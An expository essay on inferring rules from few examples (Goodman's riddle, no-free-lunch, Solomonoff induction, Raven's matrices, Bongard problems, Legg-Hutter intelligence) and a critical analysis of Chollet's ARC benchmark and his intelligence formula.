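# Learning rules from a few examples as a test of general intelligence: Chollet's argument and the ARC tasks

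## What it takes to infer a rule from a few examples

Inductive inference means working out a general rule from particular examples and applying it to new cases. Psychologists have long used small exercises of this kind in intelligence tests, and AI researchers have borrowed them to test machines. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 and has to name the next number will probably say 16, because each number is twice the one before. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3, and its fourth value is 14. This formula arises naturally in geometry, where it gives the largest number of regions into which n overlapping circles can divide a sheet of paper. Four circles therefore can't form a Venn diagram for four sets, which needs 16 regions.

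Many other formulas also fit 2, 4, 8. The product (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3, so adding a multiple of it to a formula that fits leaves the first three values unchanged but can make the fourth any number, such as 15, −3 or a million. A fourth example would rule out most of these formulas, but adding multiples of (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) would then give infinitely many new ones that fit all four. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that examples can eliminate rules but no number of examples leaves only one.

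People who answer 16 are therefore relying on an inclination to try doubling before quadratic formulas. This inclination is a prior, meaning anything a learner brings to a task before seeing its examples, whether innate, built in or learned earlier. Priors matter most in a few-shot task, which a solver has to learn from a handful of worked examples, usually two to five. With so few examples, the test question is often the first case where two rules that fit all the examples give different answers.

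### Goodman's riddle

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to defend the claim that doubling is the more natural pattern and that any sensible learner would see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* says he started from the observation that some generalizations gain support from their instances and others do not. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who happens to be a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is a third son, even though the two inferences have the same form.

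Goodman then invented the word "grue". For some future moment t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Suppose every emerald a gemologist examines before t is green. Each of them is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses differ about the next emerald dug up after t, which will be blue if all emeralds are grue.

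The usual objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. Goodman responded by adding a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The grammar and logic of the two languages give no reason to prefer one pair of words over the other.

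Goodman thought we prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in none. This describes how people choose, but leaves open whether they choose well. It also complicates comparisons between people and machines. A machine that started with a different vocabulary could reason faultlessly from the same examples as a person, arrive at a different rule, and be marked wrong.

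### No free lunch

Computer scientists came to a similar conclusion by counting. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began to publish in the 1990s, concern how learning methods compare across every possible situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods, where a method is any way of turning past mornings into a guess. Every method guesses correctly three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three and never in one. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is wrong half the time, so expecting more of the same works no better than expecting a change or flipping a coin.

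A second version of the example is closer to a few-shot puzzle. Suppose bowls differ in three yes-or-no features (hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not), so there are eight kinds. A learner has tasted six of them. Each of the other two could turn out either of two ways, which gives four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts from the six, it will be right about both in one case, right about only one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case.

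Wolpert originally took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that goes too far, because the averaging gives every history equal weight, which is far from a neutral assumption. If all eight histories are equally likely, yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's breakfast, so assuming equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, maintains that the results do not depend on equal weights. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, each beats the other under equally many priors. Both sides can agree on the weaker claim that any procedure for drawing conclusions from data must favour some rules over others, and will do badly in worlds where those rules are false.

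An old problem about drawing balls from an urn shows how much a prediction can depend on the assumptions a person starts with. A person draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Two people could both say they started with no opinion and still make different predictions. If the first treats every proportion of white balls in the urn as equally likely, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, the chance that the next ball is white is the number of white draws plus one, divided by the total number of draws plus two. This is Laplace's rule of succession, and after three white balls in a row it gives a 4/5 chance that the fourth is white. If the second treats every *sequence* of colours as equally likely, that person's estimate stays at 1/2, even after a thousand white balls.

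### Weighing rules by their length

So a learner needs a prior. The traditional advice for choosing one, Ockham's razor, is to prefer simple rules, and in the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff gave this advice a mathematical form. His version is based on algorithmic complexity (also called Kolmogorov complexity), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program any other computer can. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a two-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

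Solomonoff's proposal was to give every program a starting weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. The reason for the 2 is that a fair coin has one chance in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of spelling out any particular ten-bit program, and each further bit halves the chance. The prior probability M of a sequence x is then the sum of the weights of all the programs p whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

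No program in the sum is another one with extra bits on the end, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To predict the next item, the learner discards every program that contradicts the examples so far and divides its belief among the rest in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the examples are 2, 4, 8, and that, to use invented lengths, the doubling rule takes 10 bits to write down and n² − n + 2 takes 14. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1. Both rules fit all three examples perfectly, so the examples don't change that ratio. If these are the only two candidates, the learner should be 16/17, or about 94%, confident that the next number is 16, and about 6% confident that it is 14. Small differences in length have large effects, since four bits is only half of one typed character. The number of rules also matters, because the formula adds the weights of all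 the rules that predict the same number. Sixteen different 14-bit rules that all continued with 14 would together weigh as much as the doubling rule.

This has two well-known limits. It would settle the matter if it worked as claimed, and some of its advocates have written as though it does.

Solomonoff induction, which favors the shortest programs that reproduce the examples, cannot be computed. To be certain that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do, but some of them never finish, and no general procedure can tell which. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the practical remedy, which is to stop the search after a fixed time and keep the shortest program found so far. This approximation is usable but no longer universal. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher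 Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of zeros and ones by computing, at each step, the method's probabilities for the next digit and then writing down a digit to which it gave no more than 50%. A computer can generate this sequence, since it can run the method, but the method will never learn it. Hence no method that a computer can run will learn every pattern that a computer can produce.

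The other limit matters more directly for small puzzles. A program's length depends on the computer, or equivalently on which operations are built into its programming language. If n² − n + 2 were a basic instruction and doubling had to be built from other instructions, the lengths in the worked case could easily be 14 bits for doubling and 10 for the quadratic. The answer 14 would then get the 94% probability. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after Goodman, because it raises Goodman's problem with instructions in place of words.

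Defenders of Solomonoff's prior point to the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can imitate any other by using a translation program of fixed length, so the complexities that two machines assign to the same object can differ only by a constant. As a sequence grows, the constant matters less, and different versions of the prior almost always come to agree. This doesn't help when there are only three examples. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which is sympathetic to the approach, grants that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, someone can choose a universal computer that predicts that continuation. It recommends putting prior knowledge in front of the sequence, ideally a great deal of it, so that the learner never works from a short sequence. This is sensible, but it implies that when examples are few, the prediction depends mostly on what the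 learner already knows.

Neth adds that the standard replies to the two limits do not combine. The reply about the choice of computer is that the different priors converge in the long run, and the reply about uncomputability is that one can use approximations. But approximations that a machine can run need not converge with one another, and two of them may disagree forever. Sterkenburg also doubts whether simplicity is what makes the method work. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns any computable pattern requires it to give *some* weight to every such pattern, but not more weight to the short ones. So the theory is best thought of as an exact way to apply a preference that somebody has already fixed by choosing a language. It does not prove that short rules tend to be true.

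### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained through learning. A vocabulary test measures mostly crystallized intelligence, while a number series is supposed to measure fluid intelligence. The series 2, 4, 8 does this poorly, because anyone who works with computers has seen the powers of two many times and can answer from memory. Whether a puzzle tests fluid intelligence therefore depends on the solver's past experience as well as on the puzzle.

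The same worry motivated *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. Chollet complained that his field kept testing machines for crystallized skill, at chess or video games, when developers can produce as much of such skill as they want by building in knowledge or adding training data. He proposed to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gets from its priors and experience, and to measure it with ARC, a set of small grid puzzles in which the solver must work out each rule from a few examples. He accepted the "no free lunch" lesson that nothing is intelligent across all possible problems, so his test takes human beings as its reference point and tries to rely only on priors that nearly all of them share.

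People still argue over the proposal, partly because machines now do so well on the test. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the organization that runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 at 98.5% on the original puzzles, 95.8% on a harder set from 2025, and 100% on a third version made of interactive games. When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove a machine generally intelligent, and it repeated the point in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report on an earlier model. Some people take such scores as evidence that AI systems now learn new rules efficiently. Others suspect that the scores come from built-in human assumptions, or from training on puzzles much like the ones in the test. Since the examples always permit other rules, a correct answer shows only that the solver's priors agreed with the puzzle-maker's.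 It does not show how they came to agree, which is what the two sides dispute.

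## Earlier intelligence tests built on induction, and how machines passed them

Psychologists were testing people with small visual puzzles, each with a hidden rule, some eighty years before Chollet proposed doing the same with machines. The best-known set is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven designed in the 1930s. He wanted to measure the ability to extract and understand information from a complex situation, according to *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test* (Kunda et al., 2016). Scores on the matrices correlate strongly with scores on many other intelligence tests, so many psychologists consider the matrices one of the best single measures of general intelligence, or g. Raven's teacher, Charles Spearman, gave that name to whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

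### Raven's matrices

Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing. In the version for able adults, the solver picks the missing figure from eight answers. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, give an example in which every row contains a diamond, a square and a triangle, each with lines through it. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanted in the bottom row. Within each row, the lines are dark in one figure, striped in another and clear in the third. The bottom row has a triangle and a diamond, neither with dark lines, so the missing figure is a square with dark, slanted lines. Three of the eight answers contain a square, so someone who worked out only the shapes would still have to guess among those three.

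This is one of the easiest problems in the test. Carpenter and colleagues found that five types of rule, alone or in combination, generate nearly all the other problems. The error rates below come from 12 university students.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A feature stays the same, though it may differ in the next row | Adds almost no difficulty |
| Progression | A feature changes in steps, such as one, two and three black squares | 6% |
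| Addition or subtraction | Two of the figures combine to make the third, or one is taken away from another | 17% |
| Distribution of three | Three values, such as diamond, square and triangle, appear once each | 29% |
| Distribution of two | An element appears in two cells and is missing from the third | 56%, in problems with three or four such rules |

Students got about 16% of the problems with a single rule wrong, and 59% of those with three or four. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the students were losing track of what they had already explained, and tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a method for solving it, so that nobody had to discover one, and counted the mistakes they made in carrying it out. These mistakes had a correlation of 0.77 with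 errors on Raven's test, nearly as high as the usual correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. The method does require some abstraction, since the player has to recognize the same situation in many arrangements of discs. Even so, much of the difference between students on this test of induction seems to come from how well they keep track of intermediate results, which computers do well.

The researchers also wrote two programs to check their account of how people solve the matrices. FAIRAVEN, a set of 121 if-then rules, compares neighbouring cells, notes what stays the same and what changes, and matches the result against four of the five rule types. It repeats this until it has explained all the variation in the top row, does the same for the second row, and then uses the rules to construct the missing figure in the third. It solved 23 of 34 problems, the same as the median student.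 BETTERAVEN adds the fifth rule type, works on one rule at a time and can backtrack when a guess fails. It solved all but the two problems that did not fit the five types.

The researchers gave both programs typed descriptions of every cell instead of pictures. They based the descriptions on how a separate group of people had described the cells, with words such as "square", "line" and "striped". They argued that this did not harm their study, because people have little trouble seeing the figures and differ mainly in finding the rules. That is reasonable for a theory of why some students do better than others. But as Goodman's riddle shows, choosing the vocabulary is already much of the work of induction, and these programs were given both the vocabulary and the list of possible rules. Carpenter and colleagues define the intelligence that Raven's test measures as the ability to deal with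 novelty, but BETTERAVEN already had every type of rule it found.

When and where people grow up seems to affect their scores too, even though the test contains no words or facts. Average scores on intelligence tests rose during the 20th century, and Fox (2013) notes that they rose most on Raven's matrices and other tests that psychologists once considered culture-free. Researchers disagree about the cause, but better nutrition is one possibility.

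### Bongard problems

In 1967 the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred puzzles whose rules are hard to list in advance. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what the left ones have in common that the right ones lack. In an easy one, the pictures on the left show triangles and those on the right show four-sided shapes. In another, the spirals on the left wind in the opposite direction from those on the right. Bongard meant the puzzles as a challenge for pattern-recognition programs, and Douglas Hofstadter made them famous among AI researchers with his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

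Many rules fit the twelve pictures in a Bongard problem, but Bongard varied the irrelevant features so that the relevant one stands out. A solver who assumes that the puzzle-maker is trying to communicate a rule can therefore dismiss many accidental patterns. This assumption is a prior that people bring to the task without being told.

The solver has to state the rule, so there is no list of answers to guess from. But someone must then judge whether the stated rule is right, and a hundred published puzzles are few enough for a programmer to study one by one. Even so, progress was slow. In 2018 Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel reported that their program solved a larger share of the puzzles than any earlier program, though still far from all of them. It also combined visual features from a vocabulary that its designers had chosen.

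### Grading problems by their complexity

Raven ranked his types of problem by intuition and clinical experience, and later editors reordered the items by how many people got them wrong. Neither method helps much with a machine, which may find different things hard. In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) describes his attempt in the 1990s to calculate difficulty without reference to people. His C-test asks for the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j skips two letters at each step, so the next letter is m. It has difficulty 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12. It interleaves two simpler series, one running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one moving forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

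The difficulty of a series is its Kt, a variant of algorithmic complexity introduced by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Kt is the smallest total, over all programs that print the series, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A program that needs 1,024 steps therefore counts as ten bits longer than it is. Including running time makes the measure computable, because a short program that runs forever can no longer stop the search from finishing.

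A series can have more than one continuation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, explain that the C-test therefore uses only series whose shortest pattern has no alternative of similar complexity that also fits every letter. This makes the intended answer much less arbitrary, though they concede that it doesn't remove the dependence on the chosen computer. The test also assumes that the solver knows the order of the alphabet.

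A test-taker's score is the sum, over all difficulty levels h, of the share of correct answers at that level multiplied by h raised to a fixed power e. If e is 0, every level counts equally, while a larger e gives more weight to the harder series. In preliminary experiments with people, success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, and C-test scores correlated highly with the same people's scores on a conventional IQ test. The difficulty scale, though derived from program lengths alone, therefore orders problems roughly as people experience them, but these results can't show that a machine with a high score has whatever else goes with a high score in a person.

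A letter series is also passive, in that nothing the solver does affects what comes next. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that covered action as well. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

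Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after each action. An environment could be a game of chess, or a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer can specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is the same kind of weight that Solomonoff gave to programs. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

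The weights strongly favor simple tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying chess takes 500 bits and specifying a trivial game takes 10. Perfect chess then adds at most 2^(−500) to an agent's score, while success at the trivial game can add 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low universal intelligence. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would rank above it, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

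Nobody can calculate Υ, since K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though any practical check can look for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The analogy is good, and it applies equally to intelligence tests, since someone could build a machine that passed a particular set of them without being intelligent.

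Legg and Hutter's definition remains open to the complaint that it depends on an arbitrary choice of reference computer. They accept that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. Hernández-Orallo argues that, because a few simple environments carry most of the weight, choosing the right computer could make the formula match almost any measure of performance. He would also grade tasks by the complexity of their simplest adequate solution, since a complicated environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They kept their weighting because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses about the world, whether or not a task has a simple solution. Both approaches score only how well an agent does, whereas Chollet's definition also takes account of what the agent knew beforehand.

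### Learning a character from one example

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described a program that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main task, the program saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 characters from the same alphabet, all drawn by someone else.

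The method, called Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the simpler movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke joins the earlier ones. Given an image, the system searches for programs that could have produced it. It scores programs higher if they match the ink well and resemble how people generally draw, which it learned beforehand from pen strokes recorded in 30 other alphabets. To compare two images, it measures how well the program inferred from one accounts for the other.

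It chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a standard neural network for images. It could also draw new examples of a character by rerunning its programs with some variation. Judges who had to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

So a learner with a suitable prior can learn a whole concept from one example. This system learned part of its prior from data, and the rest came from its designers, who had decided that characters consist of strokes that join in certain ways. Nothing in the system would help it solve a matrix or continue a letter series. Later researchers mostly used an easier version of the Omniglot task, in which the 20 characters could come from different alphabets and the system trained on many more characters. Neural networks soon scored above 95% on this version. Lake and his co-authors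 observed in 2019 that the field had made much less progress on the other things people can do with a new character, such as drawing it or inventing another for the same alphabet.

### High scores without general ability

AI researchers have been giving programs human intelligence tests since at least the 1960s, when Thomas Evans's program Analogy solved geometric problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" (McGreggor et al., 2014, *Fractals and Ravens*). Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a much less ambitious program. It had about 960 lines of Perl and averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100.

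The program searches the question for keywords. If it finds "next" and "sequence" along with some numbers, it checks whether the numbers go up by a fixed amount, multiply by a fixed amount, follow the Fibonacci series (in which each number is the sum of the two before it), or fit one of a few other patterns common in IQ tests. For questions that ask for letters to complete two words, it tries everything in a word list. Sanghi and Dowe described how to handle matrices, directions, comparisons and codes, but had not yet programmed any of these. When the program could not read a multiple-choice question at all, as with pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a form it could read, and a small change of wording could make it fail.

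The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the 12 tests, and the program averaged about 106 on those and about 78 on the other four. A person's IQ would not normally differ by nearly 30 points between one author's tests and another's, so the program's overall average of 96 depends heavily on which tests were included and is weak evidence of its ability.

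Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that this result surprised them and changed their plans. They had intended to give the C-test to machines, but now had to accept that a specialized program might do well on it too. A later program came closer to following the C-test's theory. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a system that looks for short rules whose computations fit within a model of limited human memory. It solved 28 of 38 number series from an IQ test, which is better than the average person, while the mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica solved nine each. This suggests that people's preferences among rules depend on how much they can keep in their heads as well as on the length of the rules. But the system was built for number series, so its score isn't evidence of ability at anything else.

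An IQ test measures a few narrow abilities and relies on their correlation with many others. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, point out that this correlation may not hold outside the human population. Chollet makes the same argument about chess. No one is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning other things. A chess program can play well without having learned anything. Critics of this reasoning complain that whenever a machine does something clever, people stop calling it intelligent. Chollet replies that these critics confuse the programmers' intelligence with the program's.

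A neural network can learn a shortcut that no programmer intended. In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrices modelled on Raven's, which is enough to train a network on. People got 84% of the problems right, and before the end of the year a network had reached 91%. Sheng Hu and colleagues then trained networks on the eight answer choices without the matrices. Guessing would have given 12.5%. A standard image network got about 72%, and the network that had beaten people still got more than 90%.

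The flaw was that the dataset made each wrong answer by changing a single feature of the right one. If the right answer is a large black square, the wrong ones might include a large black circle, a large grey square and a small black square. Most of the choices are large, most are black and most are square, so picking the most common value of each feature gives the right answer without looking at the puzzle. Hu and colleagues produced a corrected version in which no value of a feature is more common than the others. On this version, networks that saw only the answer choices fell to chance. The network that had scored 91% with the full puzzles now scored about 46%, so it had learned something about the matrices, but far less than its original score implied.

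Sanghi and Dowe read IQ tests and wrote code for the most common questions, while the RAVEN networks found a pattern unrelated to the intended rules in thousands of training problems. Both methods work only if the format stays the same from one problem to the next. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have its editorial board and other researchers write a unique set of tests for any computer whose makers wanted a real IQ score for it. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program had already taken up the challenge. But that program had taken tests sold in shops, and Detterman was proposing questions that no programmer had seen. Until such a test was published, it would be much harder to prepare for.

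## Chollet's argument and his formula for intelligence

Like Detterman, Chollet wanted to test machines on questions that no programmer had seen. His argument for doing so has four steps:

1. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task.
2. A system's skill at a task therefore does not show, by itself, that the system is intelligent.
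3. A measure of intelligence must take account of both the system's priors and its experience, meaning the data it learned from.
4. It must also use tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew in advance, because developers who know a task can build in the solution.

### How developers buy skill

The simplest way to give a program skill is to store the answers. Chess tables list the result of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults them plays these endings flawlessly without having learned anything. Training data can also give a program skill. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a blog post about Chollet's paper, discusses OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. Professional players need less than ten years. The program beat people at first, but within days they could win after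 practising against it.

Chollet's claim that developers can reach *any* level of skill through stored answers or training data is too strong. Chess has far more positions than any computer could store, and training data helps only if the test resembles it. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, say that skill can take the place of intelligence only where the conditions are known beforehand. This is true of board games and exam formats, but not of much of everyday life. Chollet's argument can accommodate this restriction, because most of the tests he was criticizing had conditions that were known beforehand.

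A skill that can be acquired from stored answers or vast amounts of data is still evidence of intelligence when the learner had access to neither. Chollet therefore counts chess skill as evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines, because a person has time to play only thousands of games, not millions. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter note that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

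But the contrast between people and machines is less sharp than this suggests. People can also become good at chess by practising for decades and memorizing openings, so we can't infer much about a player's intelligence from their rating unless we know how long they took to reach it. And some machines do learn the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules and became stronger than the best chess program of its day by playing itself tens of millions of times. A machine that reached the same level after a thousand games would be at least as impressive as a person who did.

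Legg and Hutter resist the second step for another reason. They don't mind how an agent works internally, as long as it does well in a wide enough range of environments. A developer can prepare an agent for ten tasks, or perhaps ten thousand, but not for every one of the infinitely many tasks in their definition. That seems right in principle, but any actual test has a finite number of tasks, and a developer with a large budget can prepare an agent for many of them.

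Keeping the tasks secret makes preparation harder but doesn't prevent it. Developers who know only that a test will consist of grid puzzles can still give their program operations for rotating and recolouring grids. If researchers could measure a system's priors directly, they would not need secrecy, because they could discount whatever the developers had built in. Chollet tries to define such a measurement with his formula.

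### The formula

Chollet describes learning as an interaction between a task and an intelligent system. The task generates situations, scores the responses and supplies feedback. In chess, a situation is a position and a response is a move. The intelligent system produces a *skill program*, and this program, rather than the system itself, takes in each situation and returns a response. When researchers train a neural network to play chess, for instance, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program.

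During the training phase, the task presents a situation and the system produces a skill program, which responds to it. The system then uses feedback on the response to update itself, and the cycle repeats. Chollet calls the full record of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. When training ends, the system produces one last skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program responds to new situations without further help from the system, and it solves the task if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

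The formulas use algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and let T be the shortest one that does perfectly in training. H(S) is the length of S in bits. H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has T to work from, so it measures how much of S is missing from T. Generalization difficulty is the missing share:

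Generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

The difficulty is 0 if the shortest program for the training situations also works in evaluation, and 1 if that program is no help at all there.

Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that was not needed in the past, and he illustrates this with points on a line. A learner sees that the point −0.75 is labeled False and the point 0.15 is labeled True. One of the shortest programs that fit both is "x > 0". The next point, −0.1, is True, so this program gets it wrong. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the True point and 0.65 away from the False one. This second program is longer, even though it fits the training points no better than the first.

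The blog post suggests another possible reason why the shortest program might not be the best one. With only three examples, a program that hard-codes part of the output may be shorter than one that implements the real rule.

The example works only because −0.1 happened to be True. If it had been False, "x > 0" would have been right and the nearest-neighbour program wrong, and the two training points give no way to tell which to expect. So generalization difficulty depends partly on facts that no learner could have known. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a story in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will say yes again, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg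 and Hutter conclude that a test should reward people, on average, for preferring the simplest hypothesis, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Chollet's formula puts a task's difficulty in the numerator of the final score. Difficulty is zero when the simplest rule that fits the examples turns out to be right, so such a task adds nothing to the score, however few examples the solver needed. For example, if doubling is the shortest program for 2, 4, 8, then answering 16 scores zero. This makes some sense if the aim is to find systems that can cope with surprises, but it's awkward for a test made of few-shot puzzles. Pfister and Jud describe Chollet's own puzzles as a search for the simplest rule that fits the examples, but Chollet expected that the simplest fitting program would often fail on the test grid. Who is right depends partly on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

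The next quantity is the share of S that the system already had at the start:

Priors = (H(S) − H(S | initial state)) / H(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that contains an encyclopedia has no priors for a maze if nothing in the encyclopedia helps with mazes.

Experience is the share of S that the training data supplied:

Experience = Σ (H(S | current state) − H(S | current state, new data)) / H(S), summed over every step of training

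An example adds to experience only if it contains something relevant that the system doesn't already have. If the system fails to absorb an example, the same information counts again the next time it appears, so a slow learner accumulates a lot of experience.

Putting these together gives a score for one task:

Score = value × Σ (probability of the curriculum × difficulty / (priors + experience))

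The sum covers only the curricula from which the system goes on to solve the task, so curricula that end in failure add nothing to the score. The "value" is the threshold multiplied by a weight for how much the people running the test care about the task. The difficulty here is a version specific to the system, H(S | T, initial state) / H(S), which leaves out anything the system knew at the start. A system's intelligence is its average score over all the tasks in a chosen scope.

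### Two systems that solve the same task

Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task is 100 bits long, the task has a value of 1, and only one curriculum is possible. Two systems solve it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.4 (40 bits) | 0.9 (90 bits) |
| Experience | 0.3 (30 bits) | 0.1 (10 bits) |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 (50 bits) | 0.05 (5 bits) |
| Score | 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71 | 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.05 |

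An ordinary test would give A and B the same mark, but A's rating under the formula is about fourteen times B's. B started with nearly the whole solution, as a program might if its developers had seen the task. Most of the gap comes from difficulty, the top of the fraction, which is ten times as high for A as for B. B's priors and experience together are only 1.4 times A's. B's built-in knowledge lowers its rating both by raising its priors and by reducing the difficulty.

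A's priors and experience cover only 70 of the 100 bits, which leaves 30 to explain. If A runs without any randomness, it computes its final program only from its initial state and its data. If that program were S, priors and experience would have to cover practically all 100 bits. They can fall short only if A found a different program that also works, or guessed some of the bits correctly. If they covered everything, A's score would be at most 0.5. So part of A's advantage over B comes from luck, or from a mismatch between the program A wrote and the one the formula uses for comparison.

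### Problems with the mathematics

No one can calculate these scores for real systems, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. One can keep finding shorter programs without learning how much shorter the shortest one is. The problem is worse for Chollet's formula than for Legg and Hutter's, because his subtracts one complexity from another. If both estimates are too high by unknown amounts, their difference could be too high or too low.

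Chollet could reply, as Legg and Hutter do, that he offers a definition, not a test, but this reply helps him less than it helps them because he wanted a measure that would let researchers compare AI systems with one another and with people. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems about his formula and suggests treating the mathematics as inspiration. Most of what Gurevich likes in the paper doesn't depend on the mathematics.

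The choice of reference computer is also a problem. Changing it alters complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be huge, and Chollet's formula divides one complexity by another. Gurevich gives an example in which H(S | T) is 1 bit and H(S) is 100, for a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. If we make this change to the comparison above, the extra million bits cancel out of priors and experience, where one complexity is subtracted from another, but not out of difficulty. A's score becomes about 14,286 and B's about 10,000, so A scores less than one and a half times as high as B, down from fourteen times.

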